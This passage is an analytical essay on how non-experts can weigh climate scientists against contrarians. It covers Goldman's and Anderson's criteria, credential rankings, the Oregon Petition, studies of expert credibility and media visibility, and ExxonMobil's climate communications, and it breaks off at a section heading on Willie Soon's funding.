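# How laypeople can judge climate scientists against contrarians, and how well the criteria for doing so work

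## The problem of choosing between experts, and Anderson's proposal

The novice/expert problem is the question of how people without training in a subject can tell which of several disagreeing experts to believe. It belongs to social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people get knowledge from one another. Climate change is a standard example of the problem. The great majority of climate scientists hold that human activity is warming the planet. A much smaller number of people, the contrarians, publicly dispute that finding or the severity of the warming, and some of them have doctorates and long careers in science. A layperson, or novice, lacks the training to judge the evidence directly but can attempt second-order assessment, which means deciding what to believe by judging whom to believe.

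Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, argued in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) that laypeople can easily judge which experts to trust on climate change. She proposed that citizens check the expertise, honesty and accountability of the people who make scientific claims, and then find out whether those who pass agree with one another. A paper on journalism from the Reuters Institute at Oxford (2026) includes her criteria among its rules of thumb for deciding whom to trust.

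### Goldman's novice and two experts

In Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, Socrates asks how anyone could tell a real doctor from an impostor. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in papers of 1985 and 1991 that a layperson who relies on an expert necessarily does so blindly. In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked whether a novice can have good grounds for believing one person over another when both claim expertise and they contradict each other. He assumed that the novice has no opinions on the subject, or none she would trust, and that she lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before she has to decide.

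Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a field, more than the vast majority of people have, and the skill to apply them to new questions. Reputation is not part of the definition, so a person can pass for an expert without being one. A scientist can judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's answers with her own, but a novice has no answers to compare. Some philosophers think people may believe whatever others tell them unless they have reason not to. This principle does not help a novice when two experts disagree, because it would entitle her to believe both, and they cannot both be right.

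Goldman finds a way in through the courtroom. A juror who did not see the crime can still learn whether a witness was at the scene, and how good the witness's eyesight is, and these facts bear on the witness's reliability whatever happened that night. Similarly, a novice who cannot follow an expert's reasons may have reasons of her own for thinking that one expert has better reasons than the other. Goldman lists five places to look for them:

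- performance in argument: how each expert supports a view and deals with the rival's criticisms;
- agreement of other experts: how many of them side with each of the two;
- appraisal by experts on expertise ("meta-experts"), including the degrees and other credentials that an expert has earned;
- interests and biases: what an expert stands to gain from one answer;
- track record: how often an expert has been right before.

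Goldman trusts some of these kinds of evidence more than others. A novice has trouble judging the experts' arguments because she cannot tell whether most of the technical statements are true or how strongly they support the conclusion. She can notice when one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none. Goldman accepts this as an inconclusive sign of greater expertise, but warns that a well-coached speaker also looks quick and fluent. The size of a majority is misleading when its members merely repeat a leader, as a guru's disciples do. A financial interest is often easy to discover, but a bias that a whole discipline shares is hard for an outsider to see.

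Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. The novice can check it even if she did not know the right answers when the expert gave them, because a statement she cannot judge at one time can be plain to her at another. In 2000, an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will know. Repairs and medical treatments can be checked in the same way, since a patient who could not have named the cure can see that it worked. A person who repeatedly gets such answers right must know something that other people do not.

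The experts a novice has verified train other people and vouch for them, which gives her some reason to trust credentials and the number of experts on each side as well. But novices rarely get the chance to verify an expert. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to find out how often each expert witness has been right. Goldman concludes that the novice's prospects are "a cause for neither elation nor gloom".

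### Anderson's argument from democracy

Anderson comes to the novice's predicament from political philosophy. Critics of democracy have long complained that ordinary citizens are not up to the thinking that democracy demands of them. She doubts the complaint in general but grants that it has more force where policy depends on technical science. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Responsible policy in a technological society must rest on complex scientific research.
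2. In a democracy, policy must also be legitimate, which means that citizens have to be able to play their part in judging and assenting to it.
3. Citizens without scientific training cannot judge the merits of the research.
4. People rely on one another's word all the time, and doing so does not disqualify them as citizens so long as they can judge who deserves trust.
5. Science-based policy is therefore compatible with democracy, provided that laypeople can judge which scientists are trustworthy and whether the trustworthy ones agree, and can get the information they need for those judgments.

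The conclusion is conditional, and Anderson offers her criteria and climate example to show that the condition holds. She argues that citizens are able to judge which experts to trust, but she is much less optimistic about whether they actually do so.

Anderson leaves only some questions to scientists. Laypeople often know things from their own situation that bear on a scientific problem. Applied science can also legitimately involve value judgments, on which scientists have no special authority, and the public may criticise a theory for the values it leaves out. Her argument is about the technical questions that remain.

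### Three assessments and a rule

Anderson proposes that citizens decide whether someone's scientific testimony deserves trust by assessing the person's expertise, honesty and epistemic responsibility. Someone with expertise has access to the evidence and the skills to evaluate it. An honest person says what they believe and doesn't mislead people by leaving part of it out. An epistemically responsible person answers the evidence and objections that other competent inquirers raise.

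Epistemic responsibility is the least familiar of these, and Anderson needs it because a skilled and sincere scientist can still ignore other researchers. A layperson cannot check an experiment for mistakes, but she can find out whether the person who ran it answers to other researchers, and she takes that as a sign of whether the person is using their skills properly. Anderson calls people dogmatic if they repeat a claim while ignoring the counter-evidence. Such people give listeners no reason to think that the claim rests on a rational assessment. They are arrogant if they also expect others to accept the claim on their say-so while refusing to account for it. Each assessment has its own outward signs, such as a publication record, a funder with a stake in the answer, or a refusal to share data.

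A scientist who meets all three criteria is worth hearing, but laypeople still need a way to decide what to believe, because trustworthy scientists often disagree. Anderson thinks this disagreement is good for science, since researchers with different methods, evidence and habits of mind try out more hypotheses and check one another's biases. When the vast majority of such a varied group still reaches the same conclusion, their agreement is evidence for it, and she bases her decision rule on that agreement. Under her rule, laypeople should suspend judgment until trustworthy experts reach a consensus and then accept it, even if a handful of scientists dissent, and even if a few members of the majority have made errors or behaved dishonestly.

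The rule does not specify how large a "vast majority" must be. It also covers belief but not action. A citizen may have to vote on a policy while scientists are still arguing, and suspending judgment does not help them decide how to vote. Anderson thinks this difficulty does not arise for climate change, since she finds that the field reached consensus some time ago. Evidence for such a consensus can come from reviews of published research, surveys of experts, or statements by leading scientific bodies.

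### The climate claim and the conditions of access

"Climate change" can mean several things in an argument, and Anderson specifies the theory she has in mind. It has four parts:

- global average temperatures have been rising in recent decades;
- the main causes are rising concentrations of greenhouse gases, especially carbon dioxide and methane, along with changes in land use;
- human activity is mainly responsible for those causes, above all through the burning of fossil fuels, but also through practices such as cutting down forests;
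- the earth will go on warming unless the world limits those concentrations, with further melting of glaciers and ice caps, higher seas, and changes in the frequency of major storms, heat waves and droughts.

A person can accept some of the four parts and reject others, for example by agreeing that the planet is warming and that people are the cause while denying that the consequences will be serious. The part about the future is the least precise, because it combines several effects that scientists might predict with different degrees of confidence. Evidence that experts agree on the human cause does not necessarily show that they agree on storms. None of the four parts concerns what governments should do.

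Anderson assumes that her citizen has no more than a high-school education, which she takes to include a basic knowledge of how to get around the web. The citizen can use anything posted on the web, but not scholarly sources that are unavailable there. She counts information as readily accessible only if it is "discoverable within the first few entries of a simple Google search" or through a prominent link in one of those entries. She says that asking people to dig deeper would burden them too much.

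Anderson ran the test herself in April 2010. A search for "global warming" gave the Wikipedia article as the first permanent result, and its section on debate and scepticism began with links to three other articles, on scientific opinion, on denial and on the controversy. Most of her evidence comes from those pages. She defends using Wikipedia on the grounds that it corrects itself, tries to be politically neutral and bans original research, so contributors must cite work published elsewhere. She prefers the web to newspapers and television because rival camps online link to each other's arguments and reply to them, which lets a reader follow the exchange.

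Anderson showed that a philosophy professor who knew what she was looking for could find the information within a few clicks. She did not have high-school graduates search for it and record what they concluded. Her result also depends on which pages a search engine ranks highest, and she acknowledges that web pages change, though her later checks found no major differences in content. According to *Trusting Scientific Experts in an Online World*, people have written a great deal about echo chambers and fake news, but little about how the nature of online searching should affect the problem of expert testimony.

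Climate change was also a favourable case. Michael Fuerstein, commenting on an earlier version of the paper, objected that a similar search on supply-side economics turns up confusing terminology and no clear report of a consensus. Anderson replies that economists do agree that, at the current range of American tax rates, tax cuts do not pay for themselves through growth. She calls the public's inability to find this consensus a "democratic deficit", which knowledgeable citizens should repair by writing clear sources. The reply is fair, but it implies that a layperson's ability to judge experts depends partly on whether someone else has already published such a source.

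### How the two lists compare

Anderson's paper does not cite Goldman's, and later readers have had to match the two lists of criteria. Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, treats Anderson's criterion of epistemic responsibility as a version of Goldman's criterion of performance in argument. He also holds that her ranking of experts treats more fully the credentials that Goldman mentions under appraisal. The remaining matches are fairly clear from the two texts.

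| Goldman's source of evidence | Anderson's counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Performance in argument | Epistemic responsibility | Goldman compares two debaters; Anderson asks whether a person answers critics at all |
| Agreement of other experts | Consensus of the trustworthy | Anderson wants only experts who pass her three assessments to count |
| Appraisal by experts on expertise | Expertise | Anderson ranks people on eight levels, from laypersons to leaders of the field |
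| Interests and biases | Honesty | Anderson adds past misconduct and misleading statements |
| Track record | None | Publications, grants and prizes count as expertise; correct predictions do not |

The empty cell matters because a track record, in Goldman's sense, is something the novice can check for herself. Levy points out that Goldman means success in prediction, which is not what academics usually mean by the term. Citations, prizes and seats in national academies reflect what scientists think of other scientists. Anderson never has the citizen check an expert's predictions against what happened, even though the last part of the climate claim is a forecast and forecasts from past decades can now be tested.

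Still, past forecasts may be less useful to a layperson than they seem. Levy notes that climate contrarians dispute the temperature record and argue that scientists have manipulated it, deliberately or otherwise, to support the story of warming. A layperson who tried to check old forecasts would soon have to decide whose temperature data to trust, and so would again be choosing between experts. Levy argues that all of the criteria face this kind of problem.

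### Contrarians and doubt campaigns

A contrarian is a person, scientist or not, who publicly disputes the mainstream findings on human-caused climate change or its severity. In *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019) tracked 386 prominent contrarians and 386 expert scientists across about 200,000 research publications and 100,000 media articles. According to Cosmos' *New and old media give climate contrarians visibility*, the contrarians included academics, scientists, politicians and business people. The news report *Climate deniers get more media play than scientists* (2019) quotes the study's finding that the contrarians were 49 percent more visible than the scientists across all the media sources combined. Some of that gap probably comes from how the groups were made up, since the contrarians were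 known for their prominence and the scientists for their research. Even so, a layperson who follows the news will have come across many contrarians.

Many contrarians would reject the names their critics use. Anderson writes of "deniers" and "denialists", but they generally prefer "sceptics". A blogger at Discover magazine, who avoids "denier" because of its connotations, asked whether anyone knew a climate sceptic who was happy to be called a denier. *Labeling opinions in the climate debate*, an academic review of these terms, argues that polarised labels both reflect the antagonism of the debate and add to it. Contrarians also have their own explanation for why so many scientists disagree with them. In Levy's summary, they accuse the mainstream of groupthink, blame journal gatekeeping for the scarcity of dissenting papers, and say that climate scientists have financial incentives too.

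A doubt campaign is an organised and usually funded effort to make settled findings look unsettled to the public. A contrarian need not be part of one, and may be a sincere dissenter with no backer. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway gave the best-known account of such campaigns in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). Anderson cites it when she writes that fossil-fuel industries fund a great deal of climate change denial. The aim of a campaign can be modest. *Climate deniers get more media play than scientists* recounts that a memo during George W. Bush's first term urged party operatives to "continue to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue in the debate". The memo's author later told a Senate committee that he had been wrong.

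Under Anderson's rule, a citizen should suspend judgment until the experts agree. A campaign can therefore exploit the rule without proving that the planet is not warming, and the memo does not call for such proof. If the campaign persuades her that the experts are still arguing, she will follow the rule and still not accept a finding that the field settled long ago.

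## Checking credentials

The first step in Anderson's method is to assess expertise. She ranks people on eight levels by how well equipped they are to judge a technical question in a particular field. For the top two levels, she also lists signs that a layperson can look for. At the lower levels, a person's degrees and publications are usually enough to place them.

| Level | Who belongs there | What a layperson can look up |
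|---|---|---|
| (a) | Laypersons | No scientific degree |
| (b) | People with a bachelor's degree in a science, or a professional degree in an applied science far from the field | Degree and subject |
| (c) | Scientists with a doctorate in another field | Subject of the doctorate |
| (d) | Scientists with a doctorate in another field but with collateral expertise, such as a statistician judging how the field uses statistics | Subject of the doctorate, and which part of the question the person is discussing |
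| (e) | Scientists with a doctorate in the field | Subject of the doctorate |
| (f) | Scientists who are research-active in the field, meaning that they regularly publish in its peer-reviewed journals | List of publications |
| (g) | Scientists whose current research other experts in the field recognise and build on | Citation counts, standing of the journals, major grants |
| (h) | Leaders of the field, who have advanced theories that won consensus, opened major lines of research, or developed methods that became standard | Leading posts in professional societies, election to bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences, major prizes |

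Anderson holds that a person's testimony should carry more weight the further down the list they are, with especially steep increases from (f) onwards. In a subject as technical as climate science, she counts people at (b) and (c) as having little expertise. A doctorate in another science therefore adds less than many people would expect, and most of the weight comes from research in the field itself. Because Anderson attaches no numbers to the levels, a layperson can use them to rank two people but not to work out how many scientists at (c) would outweigh one at (g).

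### Placing someone on the ranking

Anderson thinks it is easy to rank almost anyone who speaks about science in public, since biographies and publication lists are on the web. A CV shows the subject of a person's doctorate, and Google Scholar, a free search engine for research papers, shows what they have published and how often others have cited it. Even Levy accepts that citation counts are a good rough guide to how highly researchers regard one another.

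In a blog post, *Who are the climate change skeptics?*, Lippard (2009) checked a list of sceptics in this way. The most-cited scientist he found was Lubos Motl, whose fourth-most-cited paper had 150 citations. But Motl is a theoretical physicist, and none of his publications contained the word "climate", so he belongs at (c). So does Fred Goldberg, whose doctorate is in welding technology. John Christy, a climate scientist at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, ranks much higher. He was a lead author of the 2001 and 2007 reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, and later co-wrote the US Energy Department's 2025 report. Lippard noticed that the sceptics with the best credentials in climate science, like Christy, tended to have taken part in the IPCC's work.

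George Taylor, also on the list, is harder to place because Anderson's ranking has no level for a master's degree in the field. Taylor had a master's in meteorology but no doctorate, and he ran Oregon's climate service for almost two decades. His training was much closer to the subject than Goldberg's.

### The Oregon Petition

The Oregon Petition is a list of people with science degrees that its organisers present as evidence against a scientific consensus. Arthur Robinson, a biochemist, circulated it from his Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine in 1998 and again in 2007. The 1998 version came with an article laid out like a paper in a leading journal. Signers urge the US government to reject the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, and state that there is no convincing evidence that these gases will cause "catastrophic heating" in the foreseeable future. Someone who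 accepts that people are warming the planet could still sign that statement.

By 2008 the organisers claimed 31,072 signers. Anderson reports that only 3,697 of them, or 12 percent, claimed degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences, and that 1,400 claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject. Nobody knows how many had published research in the field. According to EBSCO's *Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine (OISM)*, 29 percent of the signers had a doctorate in science, 41 percent had only a bachelor's degree, and 578 were atmospheric scientists. On the petition's website, KQED, a public broadcaster in California, found only 40 signers with training in climatology and 114 in atmospheric science. The figure of 578 presumably includes meteorologists.

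The organisers do not regard this as a weakness. They require signers to have formal training in analysing physical-science information, which for most means a degree in science or engineering, and say that every signer's education qualifies them to evaluate the research. PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, points out that a degree in veterinary medicine also counts. The organisers have a point on narrow questions. A chemist or an engineer may be able to find a mistake in the part of a climate paper that uses their methods, which is what Anderson means by collateral expertise. But signers are giving a verdict on the whole subject, and readers cannot tell from a signature how much of the research the signer has read.

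The 31,000 signers are also a small share of the people who could have signed. The blog Scholars and Rogues (2015) compared the number of signers in each group of disciplines with US government figures for the group's size. The share who signed was highest among chemists and chemical engineers, at 4.04 percent, and lowest in computing and mathematics, at 0.02 percent. The comparison shows that a very long list can come from a small minority, but it does not measure support for the mainstream view, because many non-signers may never have seen the petition.

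The signers are difficult to look up because the list gives names without employers. Grist's *Of phony petitions and attacks on science* reports a Google search for 100 of them. About 2 percent were scientists with relevant training, 15 percent were other scientists or physicians, and 40 percent had no scientific credentials. The search did not find the rest. Grist suspects that some of the missing people do not exist, but the search was done around 2002, when many working scientists barely appeared on the web.

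Scientific American's *Climate of Uncertainty* (2001) contains the best-known check on the signers. The magazine drew 30 names at random from those claiming a doctorate in a climate-related science and managed to identify 26 of them:

- 11 still agreed with the petition, including one active climate researcher, two others with relevant expertise, and eight who had signed after an informal evaluation;
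- six would not sign it today;
- three did not remember it;
- one had died;
- five did not answer.

Anderson mentions the one active researcher, the six who would not sign again and the eight informal evaluations. Her numbers are correct, but her summary makes the petition look weaker than the original result does. She omits that 11 people still agreed with it, and that two of them had relevant expertise besides the active researcher. She also omits the magazine's estimate that the signers included about 200 climate researchers, which it called "a respectable number" although a small fraction of the field. The magazine does not explain this estimate, but three relevant experts among the 20 people who answered, scaled up to 1,400, would give 210. With so few answers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 500.

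Anderson also compares the 1,400 with the 31,072 names on the 2008 list, although Scientific American was describing the original list of 17,100. The longer list may have included more people with climate-related doctorates. None of this makes the petition good evidence of a divided field, but a layperson who relied on Anderson's summary would have underestimated the number of real experts who signed it.

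### Counting publications and citations

Anderegg, Prall and colleagues (2010), in *Expert Credibility in Climate Change*, applied something close to levels (f) and (g) to 1,372 researchers named in public documents. Those in the "convinced" group had helped write the physical-science volume of the IPCC's 2007 report or signed at least one of four statements calling for action on climate change. The "unconvinced" group came from statements and petitions that expressed doubt about human-caused warming. They counted each person's climate publications and citations on Google Scholar, then dropped everyone with fewer than 20 climate papers. That left 908 researchers, of whom 93 were unconvinced. The threshold removed about 80 percent of the unconvinced group.

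Among those who remained, the convinced averaged 119 climate publications and the unconvinced 60, according to a summary by PRI, a network of investors. Other researchers also cited the convinced far more often. Scientific American's *Experto Crede* gives averages of 408 and 89 publications, but these seem to cover only the 50 most-published people in each group. The unconvinced had on average received their doctorates in 1977, ten years before the convinced, so youth does not explain the difference.

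Anderson mistakenly writes that 97 to 98 percent of the researchers with at least 20 papers supported the theory of global warming. That percentage applies only to the most-published researchers. Unconvinced researchers made up 2.5 percent of the top 200 but about 10 percent of all those with at least 20 papers (93 of 908). Neither figure estimates opinion across the whole field, because the database contained only people who had signed a statement or worked on the IPCC report.

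Some critics thought dividing scientific opinion into two camps was too crude. Anderegg and colleagues replied that only three of the 1,372 people fell into both camps, and that the unconvinced had placed themselves in that group by signing statements. Scientific American identified the three as Christy, the oceanographer Carl Wunsch and the mathematician Gordon Swaters. But it reported that Wunsch was listed because a contrarian documentary had quoted him selectively, and that Swaters issued a retraction as soon as he found his name on a contrarian letter.

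Other critics objected to treating every IPCC author as convinced. The researchers admitted that this was an assumption, but only one of the 619 authors had signed a sceptical statement, and leaving out those who had signed nothing gave similar results. Another critic, Aarstad, wrote to the journal that the dominant view might turn out to be wrong. A study of credibility cannot rule this out. The researchers answered that policymakers have to manage risk and cannot wait to find out which view is right.

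### Authority and visibility

Petersen and colleagues tested whether the experts who appear most often in the news also have the most scientific authority. If they did, a layperson could judge experts by their news coverage instead of ranking their credentials. The study included 386 contrarians and the 386 scientists with the most citations in climate research. The contrarians came from speakers at conferences of the Heartland Institute (a contrarian think tank), lead authors of a contrarian report, and people profiled on DeSmog, a website that tracks climate disinformation.

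Only 224 of the contrarians had published any papers in the climate literature that the researchers searched. Those 224 had produced 3,367 papers, against 12,665 for the 224 most-cited scientists, and the scientists had 7.6 times as many citations. Yet in 30 mainstream news outlets, the two full groups appeared in almost the same number of articles, 2,482 for the contrarians and 2,463 for the scientists. When the comparison was limited to the published contrarians and the 224 top scientists, the scientists had only 38 percent more coverage in those outlets. The average published contrarian had about 15 media articles per research paper, and the average top scientist had about one.

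Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2020), in *Addendum*, acknowledge that the way they chose the groups created a gap in authority, and say that their result comes from comparing the two kinds of prominence. They also counted every mention of a name, even in articles that criticised the person. Despite these limits, the study gives laypeople good reason not to treat a familiar name as a sign of expertise.

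### The complaint about gatekeeping

Contrarians claim that gatekeeping explains their short publication records. If so, publication counts measure their exclusion rather than their competence. Levy takes the complaint seriously because he thinks scientists tend to cite people their community respects and ignore those it regards as cranks. Contrarians also point to emails stolen from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, which included a vow to keep certain papers out of an IPCC report by redefining what counts as peer-reviewed literature. According to Scientific American, the report included the papers anyway.

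A researcher in the field made a related complaint in a letter to The Chronicle of Higher Education. The researcher had found that people treat research differently depending on its framing, and that none of 50 top climate papers in *Nature* and *Science* journals focused on the risks of overly restrictive energy policies. There may well be a bias in which consequences and policies researchers choose to study, but this gives little support to the idea that journals suppress evidence against human-caused warming.

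Stephen Schneider, a co-author of the Anderegg study who had edited the journal *Climatic Change* since the 1970s, replied that contrarians had no data on how many papers they had submitted and how many of those were rejected. He and his colleagues added that Google Scholar covers journals that are open to dissenting work. They also found a difference in training, which suppression by journals would not explain. In their samples, 30 percent of the unconvinced had no documented doctorate in a natural science, compared with an estimated 5 percent of published climate scientists. Nearly half of the rest of the unconvinced sample worked in geology.

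The comparison shows that the average unconvinced signer had less relevant training. It cannot show whether a well-trained dissenter gets the same treatment as an equally well-trained colleague. Outright exclusion is implausible because Petersen and colleagues found thousands of papers by contrarians, but some unfair discounting is possible. It would distort the upper part of Anderson's ranking more than the middle. There are so many journals that hostile reviewers can hardly be the whole reason someone has never published any climate research. The signs of levels (g) and (h), where Anderson gives testimony the most weight, depend much more directly on colleagues' opinions. Laypeople can therefore judge more reliably by checking whether someone does research in the field than by comparing the citation counts of two people who do.

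### Eminence in another field

Some contrarians have impressive credentials, but not in climate science. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, a psychology paper, uses the term "fake experts" for people who appear to have relevant expertise but usually don't. Its example is the Leipzig Declaration of 1995, an attempt to refute the consensus. Many of its 105 signatories worked in fields unrelated to climate, and 12 denied having signed it.

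The word "fake" fits badly when a person's achievements are real. Frederick Seitz, a physicist known for his work on solids, wrote the cover letter for the Oregon Petition and signed it as a past president of the National Academy of Sciences. He was then chairman of the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that disputed mainstream climate science. The academy declared that it had nothing to do with the petition and that the petition did not reflect the conclusions of the academy's expert reports. Seitz could not see why the academy felt the need to say this, and he kept citing the petition as proof that no consensus existed.

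William Happer, a Princeton physicist and member of the academy, helped found the CO2 Coalition, which argues that more carbon dioxide is good for the planet. Unlike Seitz, he can reasonably claim collateral expertise. He specialises in how atoms and molecules absorb and emit light, which he argues is the physics the greenhouse effect depends on. A layperson could place him at (d) on that narrow question. His speciality gives him no similar standing on clouds, oceans or the effects of warming on crops.

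Anderson's ranking places both men correctly if the layperson asks which field they were eminent in. Seitz was at (h) in solid-state physics but around (c) in climate science. However, Anderson lists election to a national academy as one sign of (h), and an academy title in a letter or television caption does not show the person's field.

### Where the field ends

The boundary of climate science is unclear. According to a history by the American Institute of Physics, scientists working on climate change still identified with different disciplines as they learned to communicate across them. Schneider had a doctorate in mechanical engineering and plasma physics. A layperson going by degrees alone would put him at (c), although he was one of the best-known climate scientists of his generation.

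A publication record is a better guide because it shows what a person has worked on since, but someone still has to decide which papers count. Petersen and colleagues acknowledge that their search could leave out the work of an accomplished meteorologist. Some critics of the Anderegg study wanted a stricter rule that counted only specialists in detection and attribution, the research that identifies human influence on the climate. Anderegg and colleagues replied that this rule would shrink the convinced group considerably and the unconvinced group almost to nothing. They also thought it was too narrow, since much of the evidence comes from the physics of the greenhouse effect, which scientists understood long before the first attribution studies.

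A stricter boundary around who counts as an expert does not help the contrarians on the cause of warming, but it matters more for claims about consequences. An ecologist may actively research how warming affects forests but be an outsider on how clouds affect warming, so a layperson has to rank the same person separately for each claim.

### One expert on each side

Even by checking credentials perfectly, a layperson could not learn how many experts hold each view. Suppose a field has 10,000 research-active scientists and 3 percent of them dissent from its main finding. All 300 dissenters would be at level (f) or above. A television producer could book a different one for a debate every night for about ten months. The audience would see one qualified scientist on each side, just as it would if 30 percent or half of the field dissented.

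A producer who wants a debate picks guests because they disagree, so their disagreement is no evidence of how the field divides. A panel chosen at random would be more informative. If 3 percent of scientists dissent, two picked at random will disagree about 6 percent of the time (2 × 0.03 × 0.97). If the field is evenly split, they will disagree 50 percent of the time. A disagreement between two randomly chosen scientists would therefore be some evidence of a divided field.

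Checking the guests' credentials more closely does not solve the problem. If only one dissenter in ten had a record as strong as Christy's, there would still be 30 of them, enough to supply every congressional hearing and newspaper debate on the subject for years. Scientific American estimated that the Oregon Petition's signers included a core of about 200 climate researchers, who could also fill many panels despite being a small fraction of the field.

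## Checking honesty

Scientists with excellent credentials can still mislead people, so a layperson also has to ask whether an expert is honest. Anderson gives four grounds for doubting someone's honesty and says there may be others. She accepts that some kinds of dishonesty are hard for laypeople to detect, but thinks they can recognise dishonesty when the evidence is online and takes no special knowledge to verify.

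| Ground for doubt | What a layperson can look up | What needs help from others |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict of interest, such as money from someone with a stake in the answer | Funding statements in papers; the backers that a website or think tank names | Uncovering money that nobody disclosed |
| Earlier scientific dishonesty, such as plagiarism, faked data or repeatedly citing research that does not support the claim | Retractions and published findings of misconduct | Detecting the offence; reading the research cited |
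| Misleading statements, such as cherry-picked data or quotations out of context | The full text of a quotation | Knowing which data the person left out |
| Persistently misrepresenting opponents, or falsely accusing them of dishonesty | What the opponents wrote, and whether they have protested | Finding out whether an accusation is false |

Honesty is sometimes easy to check. Anderson found that Globalwarming.org, then the third site in Google's results for "global warming", disclosed its funder, a think tank that promotes business interests. She also describes a list, compiled by the minority staff of a US Senate committee, of more than 700 scientists who supposedly rejected the theory of global warming. A website that checked the names found that many of these scientists accepted the theory and had asked unsuccessfully to be removed from the list. Laypeople don't need to understand climate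 science to accept what these scientists say about their own views.

In the best-known cases, however, the decisive evidence was in private files. Laypeople could use it only after it became public, so when that happened matters as much as what the evidence showed.

### The history in Merchants of Doubt

Oreskes and Conway follow a few American physicists who disputed the evidence on tobacco smoke, acid rain, the ozone hole and then global warming. One of them was Seitz, who later wrote the Oregon Petition's cover letter. From 1979 to 1985 he directed a programme for the cigarette maker R. J. Reynolds that gave scientists $45 million, much of it for basic medical research. In a 1969 memo, an executive at another tobacco company wrote "Doubt is our product". Large numbers of the industry's files became public only in the 1990s, through leaks and lawsuits.

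Levy writes that the merchants of doubt knowingly promote a false narrative. Oreskes and Conway argue that the physicists among them were anti-communists who saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism, and that this mattered more to them than money. If so, looking up their funding would not have uncovered the main source of their bias. Some of them may also have believed what they said, in which case they were biased but not dishonest.

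### ExxonMobil's advertisements and internal documents

Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, tested whether the oil company told the public the same things as its own staff. They examined 187 documents: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications, and 36 "advertorials", paid advertisements in the style of opinion pieces that ran in The New York Times between 1989 and 2004.

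One of the two researchers classified every document by whether it accepted or doubted that global warming is real and caused by people. The two researchers then separately classified a sample of 36 documents and agreed on the overall position of 89 percent of them. They treated doubt that the planet was warming as reasonable up to 1990, and doubt about the human cause as reasonable up to 1995, because those were the years the IPCC first reached each conclusion. Among the documents that took a position, 83 percent of the peer-reviewed publications and 80 percent of the internal papers accepted human-caused warming, compared with 12 percent of the advertorials, 81 percent of which expressed doubt.

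ExxonMobil rejects the charge. When journalists published its internal papers in 2015, it said that activists had cherry-picked employees' statements to suggest that its researchers had reached definite conclusions decades ago. It said the researchers had in fact recognised that the science was still developing. The company posted some of the papers and invited people to read them all. Supran and Oreskes did so, and in *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2017) they accused the company itself of cherry-picking.

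Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, objected that the study covered less than 3 percent of the available advertorials and did not clearly distinguish Exxon from Mobil, which were separate companies until 1999. Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, answered that no more than 4 percent of the advertorials took any position on climate change. They also checked 1,448 advertisements and reported that doing so strengthened the study's result.

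Swarup's point about the merger is better, because much of the early contrast was between what Exxon's scientists wrote and what Mobil advertised. The two researchers replied with a 1983 Mobil report, which warned that doubling carbon dioxide could warm the planet by 3 to 6°F but also noted considerable uncertainty about how severe the effects would be. The report shows that Mobil knew of the danger, though it is weaker evidence than Exxon's research programme. The objection does not apply to anything the merged company published after 1999.

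ExxonMobil also alleged a conflict of interest, saying that activists had paid for and written the study. The Rockefeller Family Fund did pay for part of it, and the fund was not neutral. It wrote in The New York Review of Books that it was selling its ExxonMobil shares because of the company's "morally reprehensible conduct". Supran and Oreskes disclosed this money, along with speaking and writing fees. Swarup cited a critical review that he said was done at ExxonMobil's request, but he did not mention that the company had paid the reviewer.

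Both sides therefore fail Anderson's first check. But a conflict of interest matters most when laypeople have only a person's word to go on, and in this dispute anyone can compare the advertisements with the internal papers.

A newspaper reader in 2000 could see at once that an oil company had paid for the advertorial and had a stake in its message. But the reader could not show that the message conflicted with the company's internal papers, because those came out 11 years after the last advertorial in the original sample. The company's scientists had published in journals all along, but few newspaper readers would have looked there.

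### How accurate the company's projections were

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) tested the company's forecasts against the temperatures that followed. The researchers found 16 projections in 12 documents dating from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections, mostly with academic co-authors, and took the other four from outside research. The researchers compared each projected trend with the observed trend up to 2019, or to the projection's last year if that came sooner. They called a projection accurate if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two trends included zero.

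Ten of the 16 projections passed, or twelve after the researchers corrected for wrong guesses about how much greenhouse gases and other human influences would heat the planet. The headline range of 63 to 83 percent comes from different ways of counting, since some documents contained several scenarios. The average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04, which matched academic and government models of the period.

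The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, where 100 percent is a perfect match and zero is no better than predicting no change. The average was 67 percent across all the projections and 72 to 75 percent for those from the company's own models. For comparison, the climate scientist James Hansen's 1988 projections scored between 38 and 66 percent on temperature over time.

The accuracy test is somewhat lenient, because a projection with wide error bars passes more easily. It also doesn't measure honesty, because nobody at Exxon in 1982 could have known that the forecasts would come true. An internal document from that year noted that there was not yet unambiguous evidence of warming, and the company is right that its researchers were uncertain then.

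ExxonMobil's later statements are harder to defend. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions, although the company's own scientists had by then been publishing predictions for 15 years. Supran and his two colleagues acknowledge their involvement in the issue, including that two of the three have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies.

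### Willie Soon's funding

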